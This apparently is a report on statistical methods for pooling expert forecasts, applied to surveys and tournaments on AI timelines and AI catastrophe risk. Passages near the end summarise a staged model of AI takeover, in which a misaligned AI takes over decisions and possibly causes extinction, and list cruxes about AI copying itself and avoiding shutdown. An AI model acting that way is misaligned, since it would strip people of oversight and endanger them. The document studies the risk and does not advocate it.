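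| 7.5% | 5.0 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 15% | 7.4 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

Quantile averaging beats the average member in every row, but of these three outcomes it beats the linear pool only at 7.5%, an outcome that both camps consider very unlikely.

How much disagreement to include also depends on what the combined forecast is for. Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2015) argue in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity* that a policy maker who relies on an average forecast should measure its uncertainty by the average of the individual forecasts' variances, which includes the risks particular to each forecaster, rather than by the variance of the average forecast. In the algebra above, their measure corresponds to the left-hand side, which exceeds the squared error of the average by D.

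### Repairs that keep both peaks

Gneiting and Ranjan study two ways to correct a linear pool that is too wide. One, the spread-adjusted pool, scales the width of each person's curve around its median by a factor c before pooling. In their simulation the best value of c was 0.78. In the invented panel, that value would reduce the camps' standard deviations to 0.78 and 2.3 points. Both peaks would stay where they are, and the valley between them would deepen. The total standard deviation would fall only from 6.5 to 6.3, because most of it comes from the distance between the camps.

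The beta-transformed pool leaves the individual curves alone and adjusts the pooled CDF:

G(x) = B(Σ wᵢFᵢ(x)),

where B is the CDF of a beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1. If both of its parameters are 1, nothing changes. Equal parameters above 1 move probability from the outer tails towards the middle of the pooled forecast. The transformation changes the height of the CDF at each growth rate, so the plateau between 5% and 9% stays a plateau, but at a new height. With both parameters at 1.5, close to the estimates in the simulation, the slow world's share rises from 60% to 63%. With both at 5, it rises to 73%.

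This side effect matters when experts are split into two camps. The organiser estimates the parameters from past questions; Gneiting and Ranjan used 500 simulated cases. If the past questions were ordinary single-peaked ones, a correction meant to fix the pool's width would also give the majority camp more weight, even though those questions give no evidence about which camp is right about AI.

Trimming has the same side effect. Some organisers drop the most extreme forecasts from each end before pooling, to make the result narrower. Dropping 20 from each end of the invented panel leaves 40 slow and 20 fast forecasters, so the fast world's share falls from 40% to 33%. When a pool is too narrow, statisticians suggest dropping the most central forecasts instead. Dropping the 20 most central here removes only slow forecasters and leaves the panel evenly split.

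When a panel is divided, it is better to cluster the forecasts before pooling them, because noise within a camp and disagreement between camps should be treated differently. The organiser sorts the forecasters into camps that share a model of the world, uses quantile averaging within each camp, and then combines the camps' curves with a linear pool. Suppose that individual centres in the slow camp are scattered around 2.5% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and those in the fast camp around 15% with a standard deviation of 2 points. A linear pool of all hundred forecasts would widen the two peaks to standard deviations of 1.1 and 3.6 points. Clustering first preserves both peaks and keeps their standard deviations at 1 and 3 points.

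Clustering can also create camps that don't exist. If the forecasts' centres were spread evenly from 0% to 12% growth, and each person's standard deviation were 1 point, the linear pool would be broad and flat. Software set to find two clusters would split the panel at 6%, and quantile averaging within each cluster would then produce two sharp peaks, at 3% and 9%. The organiser should test for a gap between the centres before clustering. Grouping people by their written reasons is safer than grouping them by their numbers, because the reasons are separate evidence that two models exist. The organiser should also show the plain linear pool next to the clustered version so readers can see how much of the dip between the peaks comes from clustering.

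In a repeated survey, the pool can also change because different people answered. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), a study of inflation surveys, warns that pooling whichever forecasts are available can produce artificial changes in uncertainty and tail risk. Filling the gaps with people's previous answers can have the same effect. If ten members of the invented fast camp skipped the next survey, the pool's chance of growth above 9.3% would fall from 39% to 32%, although nobody had changed their mind. The median can move much further. If 25 members of the slow camp skipped it instead, the fast camp would have a majority and the median forecast would jump from 2.5% to 15%. Comparing only the people who answered both surveys avoids this problem.

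### The mean and the median in the Expert Survey

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI shows how much this choice affects a headline result. Its published results use the linear pool, which averages the respondents' probabilities for each year. Adamczewski prefers the median. He also combines the questions about tasks and occupations, and uses more flexible curves.

| Aggregate | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
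|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, all tasks | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Mean, all occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Median, tasks and occupations combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The published report gives 2116, not 2110, as the 50% date for occupations. The rows cover different questions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the median. But the panel is divided, and the linear pool reaches 80% only in 2843 because a minority of respondents give full automation a low probability even for 2500. The median passes 80% once more than half of the respondents are above that level, however low the others are.

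In the simple model of the automation answers described earlier, each expert's uncertainty about the date has a standard deviation of 0.36 on a logarithmic scale of years, and the experts' median dates have a standard deviation of 1.1 around 70 years. The linear pool combines both sources of spread, so its standard deviation is √(0.36² + 1.1²) = 1.16, while the median's is 0.36. Both methods put the 50% date in 2093, but the range from the 20% date to the 80% date is 2049 to 2208 for the linear pool and 2075 to 2118 for the median. A reader who saw only the median's range would think that the experts had roughly agreed on the date.

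Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real answers to every question checked. The median starts below the mean, overtakes it in later years, and is always more concentrated. When most respondents give probabilities near 0%, the median is also near 0%, while the optimistic minority raises the mean. Later, when most give probabilities near 100%, the pessimistic minority lowers only the mean.

Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same answer for probabilities and for years. Averaging the years fails because a few enormous answers push every date almost infinitely far into the future. Averaging the log odds also fails, because many of the fitted curves are practically at 0 or 1. Adamczewski is much more confident about another change, showing the range of individual forecasts around the aggregate. This range reveals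 disagreement even when the aggregate erases a peak. The median gives a 20% chance of automation by 2048, but a quarter of the respondents gave less than 1% and another quarter more than 60%.

### LEAP's pooled distributions and the 51%

LEAP's researchers, Murphy and colleagues, use a linear pool. They fit a curve to each expert's three quartiles, using a beta distribution for quantities with two limits, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for quantities with one. They then mix the curves and draw samples from the mixture. They acknowledge that this may not be the most accurate way to combine the forecasts, but they use it to show the full variation in what the panel believes.

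They also report the medians of the experts' quartiles, so we can compare the linear pool with the median on real AI forecasts. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the pool's middle half runs from 7.3% to 34.6%, while the median quartiles are 9% and 28%. For the share of new drug sales in 2040 that will come from AI-discovered drugs, the pool's middle half runs from 8.4% to 53.8%, while the median quartiles are 10% and 43%. In both cases, the range between the median quartiles is more than a quarter narrower than the pool's.

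The finding that 49% of the variation is within forecasters and 51% between them comes from the law of total variance. To draw from the pool, pick a forecaster i with probability wᵢ, then draw an outcome X from that person's curve, which has mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ. The distance from X to the pool's mean m̄ has two parts:

X − m̄ = (X − mᵢ) + (mᵢ − m̄).

Squaring both sides and averaging gives the pool's variance. For any one forecaster, X − mᵢ averages zero, so the product of the two parts drops out, leaving

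Var(X) = Σ wᵢvᵢ + Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − m̄)².

The first sum measures each forecaster's own uncertainty, averaged across the panel, and the second measures disagreement between forecasters. For the invented panel, the sums are 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.2 and 0.6 × 5² + 0.4 × 7.5² = 37.5.

LEAP's 51% is an average over questions, and the share of variance that comes from disagreement between forecasters varies. Disagreement accounts for 47% of the variance in forecasts of ride-hailing trips by autonomous vehicles in both 2027 and 2030. For AI-discovered drugs, it accounts for 59% in 2027 and 2030 and 52% in 2040. For work hours, it rises from 35% in 2025 to 47% in 2030, as the total standard deviation grows from 5.7 to 22 percentage points. The share is much lower in the economists' growth forecasts, at about 16%, with the other 84% of the variance within forecasters.

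A share of 51% is little evidence of how many peaks there are. Two equal camps with equally wide normal curves would produce it if their means were 2.04 standard deviations apart. That is barely above the minimum of 2 for two peaks, so the valley would be too shallow to see. A single broad spread of opinion can produce it too. The organiser has to look at the pooled curve and the individual forecasts behind it.

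The share does bear on whether the pool is too wide. If forecasters are calibrated, the variance between their forecasts can't regularly exceed the average variance within them, so the between-forecaster share can't stay above 50%. LEAP's average is at that limit, and the drug forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are well above it. This suggests that many experts' stated ranges are too narrow, which weakens the argument for replacing LEAP's pool with something narrower. The evidence is indirect, because the limit applies to averages over many questions and a single question can exceed it by chance. Much of the variance also comes from beyond the quartiles, where the fitted curves are extrapolations.

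The curve fitting limits which peaks the pool can show. A gamma curve never has two peaks, and a beta curve can have them only at its two limits, such as 0% and 100%. LEAP's pools can therefore show two camps of experts, but usually not two peaks within one expert's forecast. The 49/51 split covers only the first three surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute had run eight by mid-2026, so the split may have changed.

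## Combining many people's probabilities of one catastrophe

Each person answers a question such as "Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?" with one probability, so the organiser has no curves to pool. Suppose ten people answer, split like the invented panel whose camps put the chance at 0.1% and 30%. The table shows four ways to combine their answers and how each result changes if one or two sceptics join the worried camp.

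| Method | Six at 0.1%, four at 30% | Five and five | Four at 0.1%, six at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 15% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.1% | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Arithmetic mean without the two highest and two lowest answers | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Arithmetic mean | 12% | 15% | 18% |

The organiser finds the geometric mean of odds by turning each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplying the ten odds together, taking the tenth root and converting the result back into a probability. This is the same as averaging the log-odds. Here six of the odds are about 0.001 and four are about 0.43, so the pooled odds are 0.001^0.6 × 0.43^0.4, or 0.011, which is a probability of 1.1%. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities doesn't work, because it gives 1.0% for extinction and 86.7% for survival, which don't add up to 100%.

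AI forecasting dashboards often show the median, which does not reflect the worried camp's forecasts until that camp makes up half the panel. Each expert who moves to the worried camp raises the arithmetic mean by 3 percentage points and nearly doubles the geometric mean of odds.

### What each method assumes about the disagreement

Random errors in judging the same evidence are a poor explanation for this panel's forecasts, because they would rarely produce two tight groups whose odds differ by a factor of more than 400. If the ten people did differ only through random errors, averaging would cancel them, provided the organiser used a scale where errors in both directions are equally likely. For example, if people double the odds as often as they halve them, the geometric mean of the odds is the right average. If a few people make wild errors, the median is safer.

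People may also differ because each has separate evidence. Suppose two people start at 10%, and each independently finds something that raises their probability to 20%. Each discovery multiplies the odds by 2.25, so someone who knew about both would be at 36%. Any average of the two answers gives 20%. If everyone starts from the same log-odds L₀ and the pieces of evidence are independent, the right combination is

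L = L₀ + Σ(Lᵢ − L₀),

where Lᵢ is each person's log-odds. The formula adds up the changes of mind instead of averaging them.

In the ten-person panel, the result depends heavily on the starting point. It is 94% if everyone started at 0.5%, 3% if they started at 1%, and 0.006% if they started at 2%. An organiser can't use the formula as it stands, because there is no agreed starting probability for extinction caused by AI, and ten people who follow the subject have probably read many of the same arguments. The formula does give some support to the geometric mean. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) shows that when people share a starting point, geometric pooling can agree with a Bayesian who treats everyone's opinions as evidence, while linear pooling can do so only in trivial cases.

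The third possibility is that the camps have rival models of the world and one of them is right. If the sceptics' model has a 60% chance of being right, the law of total probability gives 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 30% ≈ 12%, which is the weighted arithmetic mean. Each weight should be the probability that the model is right, and the size of the camp is only a rough substitute for it.

The arithmetic and geometric means respond differently to new evidence. Suppose an experiment produces a result that all ten people agree is three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each person triples their odds. The geometric mean rises to 3.3%, whether the organiser combines the answers before or after this update. The arithmetic mean rises to 29% if the organiser combines first and then updates, but only to 23% if everyone updates first.

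If the camps have rival models, this inconsistency comes from leaving the weights unchanged, though some people regard it as a reason to prefer the geometric mean. The worried camp gave the result a higher probability than the sceptics did, so the result also raises the chance that the worried camp is right, from 40% to 52%. With the new weights, the arithmetic mean is 29% in either order.

### Extremizing

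If people have separate evidence, their average is too close to 50%, so many forecasting projects extremize it by moving it closer to 0% or 100%. The usual method raises the combined odds to a power d above 1. With d = 1.5, the panel's geometric mean falls from 1.1% to 0.12%, almost exactly the sceptics' answer. Raising d to 2.5 gives about 1 in 74,000, far below anyone's answer.

Extremizing away from 50% makes little sense for an event that everyone considers unlikely. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) instead move the arithmetic average away from the prior, the estimate someone would give without any of the experts' evidence. In their example, the prior is the historical average growth rate of 3%, and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The models average 1.3%, which is below the prior, so extremizing gives a forecast lower than 1.3%.

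With seven experts, picking one at random is guaranteed to achieve at least 14% of the reduction in squared error, compared with the prior, that a person with everyone's evidence could achieve. Averaging the forecasts achieves at least 25%, and extremizing the average achieves at least 31%. The extremizing factor that gives the best guarantee approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows.

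The guarantee holds only if each additional expert's evidence adds less than the previous expert's. It fails, for example, when two experts each see a different one of two coin tosses and forecast whether the tosses differ. Both say 50%, and no average of their forecasts can recover the answer, although together they know it. Neyman and Roughgarden also show that the right amount of extremizing depends on how much evidence the experts share. The organiser shouldn't extremize at all if the experts all have the same evidence, but should extremize a lot if their evidence is independent.

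A probability is the expected value of an outcome coded 1 or 0, so the method applies to the panel's arithmetic mean of 12%. With a factor of 1.5, the method raises the mean to 18% if the prior is 1% and lowers it to 8% if the prior is 20%. Without a prior, the organiser can't tell whether to raise or lower the mean. If the camps interpret the same evidence through different models, they have no separate evidence to combine, so extremizing is not justified.

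### Trimming, capping and answers of zero

In the original panel, trimming one answer from each end before averaging gives 11%. Trimming two from each end gives 10%, three gives 7.6%, and four gives 0.1%, which is the median because only the two middle answers remain. A related method, winsorizing, replaces the extreme answers with the nearest remaining ones. Replacing up to three answers at each end leaves the panel's mean at 12%, but replacing four lowers it to 0.1%.

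Wang and colleagues report little consensus in the literature on whether the mean or the median is more accurate for forecasts of quantities. They also cite a study that favoured trimmed and winsorized means when forecasts vary widely. That advice suits a panel with a few careless answers at the extremes, but if the panel is split into two camps, trimming reduces the smaller camp's share, as it does when pooling whole distributions.

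The geometric mean of odds can't handle answers of exactly 0% or 100% properly. A single 0% makes the result zero, unless someone else answers 100%, in which case the result is undefined. The arithmetic mean barely changes, since replacing one sceptic's 0.1% with zero moves it from 12.06% to 12.05%. An organiser using the geometric mean has to replace the zero with some small number. The result is 1.1% if that number is 0.1%, 0.6% if it is one in a million, and 0.3% if it is one in a billion.

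Capping every extreme answer has an even larger effect. Raising all answers below 1% to 1% makes the panel's geometric mean 4.3%, and raising all those below 10% to 10% makes it 16%. Adamczewski tried capping on the Expert Survey on Progress in AI but rejected it for headline results because the choice of cap is subjective and changes the answer so much. In that survey, the arithmetic mean roughly matched a geometric mean with all probabilities limited to between 10% and 90%, which shows how little the arithmetic mean responds to differences between very small probabilities.

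Asking a person who typed zero how small a chance they meant is better than applying a cap. If they can't say, the published result should show the combined probability with several values in place of the zero.

### Each scoring rule has its own average

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, connect the choice of average to the choice of scoring rule. For a yes-or-no event, let g(p) be the difference between the score that a forecast of p earns if the event happens and the score it earns if it doesn't. Their combined forecast p* is the one that satisfies

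g(p*) = Σ wᵢ g(pᵢ),

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Under the Brier score, g rises in a straight line with p, so p* is the arithmetic mean. Under the logarithmic score, g is the log-odds, so p* is the geometric mean of odds.

Matching the averaging method to the scoring rule guarantees a better score than the organiser would get on average by submitting the answer of one of the ten people picked at random. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a randomly picked answer would score 0.795 on average if the catastrophe happens and 0.036 if it doesn't. The arithmetic mean scores 0.773 and 0.015, an improvement of about 0.02 either way, and no other forecast guarantees a larger improvement. Under the logarithmic score, the geometric mean of odds gives the largest guaranteed improvement, which is 0.13 whether or not the catastrophe happens.

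Neyman and Roughgarden regard the choice of scoring rule as a value judgement. The logarithmic score treats 1% and 0.1% as very different forecasts, while the Brier score treats them as nearly the same. Someone who cares about that difference when scoring forecasts has a reason to care about it when combining them. But the guarantee compares the average only with a randomly chosen panellist. It doesn't show that 1.1% or 12% is close to the truth, or help decide which camp is right.

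### Results on ordinary questions

Large tests on questions with known answers mostly favour the geometric mean of odds. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Satopää, Baron and colleagues used forecasts from more than 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds had a better Brier score than the arithmetic mean or the median, and an extremized version did better still. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that linear pooling (the arithmetic mean) is still far more common than logarithmic pooling (the geometric mean of odds).

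The pattern was similar on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The table gives the average log loss, where lower is better. In the last column, more recent forecasts get greater weight.

| Method | Equal weights | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.439 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.418 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.410 | 0.370 |
| Geometric mean, extremized away from 50% | 0.391 | 0.350 |
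| Geometric mean, extremized away from 36% | 0.377 | 0.340 |

The geometric mean of odds also beat the arithmetic mean on the Brier score, so a method doesn't necessarily perform best on the score it is paired with. Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds.

Both extremized rows benefit from hindsight. The first uses the power (about 1.5) that worked best on these same questions. The second uses 36%, the share of the questions that turned out "yes", which nobody knew in advance. Extremizing also corrects for a crowd that is too cautious, as Metaculus forecasters were before 2020, but they later became better calibrated. In a similar set of questions, when the power was chosen using only the previous hundred questions, extremizing gave almost no advantage on roughly the last 200.

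These results may not carry over to extinction, for several reasons. The methods often nearly agree on ordinary questions. For answers of 20% and 60%, for example, the arithmetic mean is 40% and the geometric mean of odds is 38%. A small average advantage on such questions is weak evidence for choosing between 1.1% and 12%.

Very low answers also deserve less trust on an extinction question, because nobody would be left after an extinction to penalise the forecasters who gave them. The geometric mean is the method most affected by such answers.

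Human extinction also can't happen repeatedly, so there is no series of outcomes for comparing the two averages. With 24 independent risks of this kind, an organiser could start to tell the averages apart. If each risk had a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of seeing none would be less than 5%, compared with about 76% if each had a 1.1% chance. A more relevant test than the overall ranking would compare the methods only on resolved questions where forecasters had split into two distant clusters.

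### Uncertain inputs and mostly safe worlds

Another argument for a low number is based on the steps that lead to a catastrophe. In Joe Carlsmith's model of AI risk, a catastrophe requires six steps, from strong incentives to build powerful AI agents to those agents permanently disempowering humanity. In a survey, 42 people from online communities concerned with AI risk gave a probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps had happened. Multiplying their average answers gives about 19%.

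That calculation leaves out the uncertainty in each input. A simulation drew one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Each product is the risk in one world we might be in. The risk was below 3% in about half of these worlds and above 35% in 7.6% of them. The geometric mean of the odds was 1.6%, which the argument's proponent offered as the best single estimate.

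The lopsided shape comes from multiplication. One very low factor brings the product down, and no other factor can make up for it, because a probability can't exceed 100%. In an invented example, each of six steps has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with even odds and independently of the others. In 89% of worlds, at least two steps are at 10% and the total risk is below 0.7%. In one world out of 64, every step is at 90% and the risk is 53%. The average risk over all worlds is 1.6%, and more than half of that comes from the one world in 64 where every step is at 90%.

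The shape of the distribution is informative, but if the simulation is right, the probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of the simulated worlds, 9.65%, rather than the geometric mean, 1.6%. The geometric mean is too low because the 7.6% of worlds with a risk above 35% add at least 0.076 × 35% ≈ 2.7% to the overall probability on their own.

To see why, suppose the ten panellists are engineers judging whether a dam will fail, and the sceptics' model has a 60% chance of being right. A ticket that pays $100 if the dam fails is then worth $12.06 on average, so someone who sold such tickets at the geometric price of $1.12 would lose an average of almost $11 on each.

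The simulation takes its method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why we see no alien civilisations, a problem where the average is misleading. If we are equally likely to be in a universe with a million civilisations and in one with none, the average number is 500,000, yet there is a 50% chance of finding nobody. The average misleads here because it is a number of civilisations, not the probability of finding one. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, because the average, weighted by how likely each world is, is itself a probability.

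The simulation also mixes different people's answers, as if a person's answer on one step were unrelated to their answer on the next. Suppose a sceptic gives 20% for each of six steps and a worried person gives 90%. Their overall probabilities are 0.006% and 53%, which average 27%. If the simulation draws each step separately from either person, the average falls to 2.8%, because most simulated worlds mix the sceptic's low probabilities with the worried person's high ones. In the survey, keeping each person's six answers together raised the arithmetic mean from 9.65% to about 17%, although missing answers may explain part of the difference.

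A chain of required steps can also leave out other routes to the catastrophe. If a catastrophe can happen in two independent ways, each with a 10% chance, its total probability is 19%. A forecaster who considers only one of them will report 10%, however carefully they treat the uncertainty of each step.

### When the spread behind the average matters

The spread matters if we can learn which camp is right before we have to act. Suppose a precaution costs 5 units and prevents a catastrophe that would cost 100. At a 12% risk, the expected loss without the precaution is about 12, so it is worth paying 5. If research could first establish which camp is right, we would pay 5 only if it was the high camp, and otherwise accept an expected loss of 0.1. The expected cost would fall to 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 2.06, so the research is worth almost 3 units. If all ten people had said 12% for the same reasons,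 there would be no rival models to decide between.

Observing a repeated risk can provide the same information. Suppose the camps' numbers are the yearly chance of a serious but survivable accident. After five years without one, the probability that the worried camp is right has fallen from 40% to 10%, and the risk for the next year has fallen from 12% to 3%. Using 12% as a fixed yearly rate would miss this decline.

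The spread also matters when many outcomes share one cause. Suppose ten plants use the same AI control system, and each has a 12% chance of an accident. The table compares independent risks with a case where one camp is right about all ten plants.

| | Independent risks | One camp right about all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of accidents | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Chance of at least one | 72% | 39% |
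| Chance of three or more | 11% | 25% |

A shared cause makes both accident-free years and years with many accidents more likely. An insurer that can afford two accidents but not three therefore needs to know about the two camps, even though the average for each plant is the same.

### A staged model of AI takeover

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe another sequence. AI first becomes able to do every economically valuable task better than people, then takes over the main decisions. If its goals are compatible with human flourishing, the result is great abundance. If they aren't, humanity may go extinct, either immediately or later, when a risk that has been building up is realised or the AI gains new information or abilities.

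Staged questions can show that people's single numbers refer to different things. Growiec and Prettner note that "p(doom)" typically means the probability of human extinction this century, while a conditional version assumes that advanced AI has arrived. If someone puts the chance of extinction at 30% given advanced AI, and the chance of advanced AI this century at 50%, their probability that it arrives this century and extinction follows is 15%.

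The stages also share causes. The following numbers were invented for this report to show the effect. The AI has an 80% chance of arriving, and then a 75% chance of taking over. Aligning it is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the AI has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction. If it is hard, those chances are 90% and 70%.

Averaging each stage separately gives 50% for misalignment, 40% for extinction and a total of 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12%. Multiplying within each world before averaging gives 0.8 × 0.75 × (0.01 + 0.63) / 2 = 19%. An organiser who publishes only the panel's average for each stage would lead readers to the lower number. As with the conditional dates for AGI, the organiser should multiply each person's answers before averaging, and also ask whether one underlying uncertainty affects several stages.

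Because extinction could be delayed, people can learn only so much by waiting. Suppose a takeover has happened, the AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and a misaligned AI has a 40% chance of causing extinction in the first ten years. After ten years without extinction, the probability that the AI is misaligned has fallen only from 50% to 37.5%. Growiec and Prettner expect a takeover to be irreversible, so even a clear warning might come too late to act on. Research to determine whether the AI is aligned therefore has to be completed before the takeover.

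They then model how much a planner acting for all of humanity would pay to reduce the risk. The planner would pay a great deal even if the probability of catastrophe were low, and might decide not to build such AI at all if the risk could not be eliminated. The gains can outweigh the risk of extinction only if the benefits of extra wealth have no upper limit, and even then the planner would pay a remarkable amount for safety. On these assumptions, choosing between 1.1% and 12% affects how much to spend on safety more than whether to spend anything.

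## What tournaments and panels on AI risk have found

Typical forecasts of an AI catastrophe this century range from about 0.1% to 20%, depending on who answers and what counts as a catastrophe. Most studies publish one median for each group. Medians that are far apart may come from two camps with hardly anyone between them, from groups that overlap widely, or from a long tail of worried people in a mostly sceptical population.

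### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts from several fields how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe or human extinction by 2100. It defined a catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median forecasts for both outcomes and for the arrival of AGI, which Nick Bostrom would judge. The expert column covers only AI specialists.

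| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| AGI by 2100 | 75% | 87% |

Dividing each group's median forecast for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests that the groups held similar views on how likely an AI catastrophe would be to end in extinction (18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts). They disagreed much more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe.

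Different expectations about the arrival of AGI explain little of this gap. If extinction requires AGI, the medians imply a risk given AGI of about 0.5% for the superforecasters and 3.4% for the AI experts, so the ratio between the groups falls only from 8 to 7. Assuming that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters more than quadrupled their extinction forecast, to above 1.5%, but the AI experts' forecast was 3% even without that assumption.

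The two groups' date forecasts overlapped. One question was when an AI system would pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation with people trying to expose it as a machine. According to an account that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters' median was 2060 (90% range 2035 to 2120) and the AI experts' median was 2046 (range 2029 to 2100). One team's summary of its discussions attributed the difference mainly to method, since some members extended the trend of the last few years while others pointed to 75 years of predictions whose dates had proved too early.

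Some of these medians come from very few people. Only five AI experts answered the AGI question, compared with about 30 superforecasters. Medians from such small groups can change a lot when more experts are asked. In the tournament, five AI experts gave a median probability of 25% that world GDP would be more than 15% above its previous record in some year before 2100. When 23 AI experts answered the same question in a follow-up survey, their median was 5%. The choice of experts is a more likely cause of this drop than the survey's lack of prizes and discussion, because the superforecasters' median hardly changed (from 2.75% to 3%).

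The tournament rewarded persuasive reasons as well as accuracy, but *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that in four months of discussion neither side materially changed the other's views. Forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the results record opinion from before most people had used a modern language model.

One wide spread of answers, with AI experts mostly in its upper half, is at least as plausible as two camps, even though the groups' medians differ. The superforecasters' and AI experts' extinction medians are about 2.1 apart in log-odds. If the groups were equal in size and each formed a bell curve on that scale, the combined answers would have two peaks only if each group's standard deviation was below about 1.05. Two-thirds of the superforecasters would then have to fall between roughly 0.13% and 1.1%,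 a narrow range for an event with no precedent. A plot of every participant's log-odds, coloured by group, would show which description is right, provided it also marked the answers of exactly zero.

### Eight weeks between chosen opponents

To explain the stalemate, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were perhaps new to the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this explanation in an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which 22 people spent eight weeks on AI alone.

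The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group had 11 experts, whom the organisers found through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The sceptics worked a median of 80 hours and the concerned participants a median of 31. Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

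The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% over the project, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap in percentage points shrank by a fifth, but the concerned group's odds were still about 200 times the sceptics'. Argument explains only part of the change, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

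Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, which counts against Alexander's explanation but doesn't rule it out, because 31 hours is not long and the participants had already taken sides.

This study has the clearest two camps of any on the subject, but only because the organisers recruited participants to form them. Its report lists each person's forecast in an appendix, so readers can check how few fell between the camps. A gap there would reflect the recruitment and would not show that AI experts in general are split. The study is better evidence that the camps are stable, since participants who understood each other talked for two months and barely changed their forecasts.

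The recruitment also makes it hard to tell why the two groups disagreed, because they differed in profession, social circle and probably temperament. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met deadlines more often, and that some early reviewers suspected the concerned group was more open to new experiences.

### Questions that might have moved them

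The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that resolve sooner (mostly by 2030) and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would change their views. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without one.

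Even so, for the median pair of one person from each group, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer to this question would narrow the expected gap by only about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

The law of total probability gives a reason to expect small numbers here. A coherent forecast is the average of the forecasts a person would make after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If two people agree on those likelihoods, their expected gap in percentage points after learning the answer can't be smaller than today's gap. The gap can shrink in expectation only if they disagree about the crux or if at least one of them has made incoherent forecasts. The table shows an invented pair who disagree about the crux.

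| | Chance that METR finds the abilities | Catastrophe risk now | Risk if METR finds them | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 80% | 25% | 28% | 13% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 24.5 | 25.9 | 12.9 |
| Ratio of the two risks | | 50 | 13 | 130 |

A positive finding slightly widens the gap between this pair's forecasts in percentage points but greatly reduces their ratio. A negative finding halves the gap in points but more than doubles the ratio. An organiser who wants to know whether evidence has brought two camps together therefore has to choose a scale before the evidence arrives. The 5% in the collaboration is measured in percentage points, a scale on which the concerned person's movements account for nearly all of the change in the gap.

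Cruxes were more useful for showing what would change each person's own forecast. For at least half the participants in each group, some question was at least 5–10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples of questions this informative. A concerned person at 25% might see a one-in-five chance of an answer that would lower their forecast to 6.2%, while any other answer would raise it to 29.7%. A sceptic at 1% might see a one-in-five chance of an answer that would raise their forecast to 3.4%, while any other answer would lower it to 0.4%.

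However, the best questions differed between the two groups. The concerned group's were about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI ability, which take up much of the public debate, were weak cruxes for both groups.

One of the most informative questions for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that a change of mind by trusted people would signal surprising new evidence, but they can't rule out simple deference. Either way, members of a camp would tend to change their forecasts together, so eleven forecasts from one camp contain less evidence than eleven independent ones.

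### A longer horizon and more kinds of harm

Both camps thought powerful AI was likely, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Asked when AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450.

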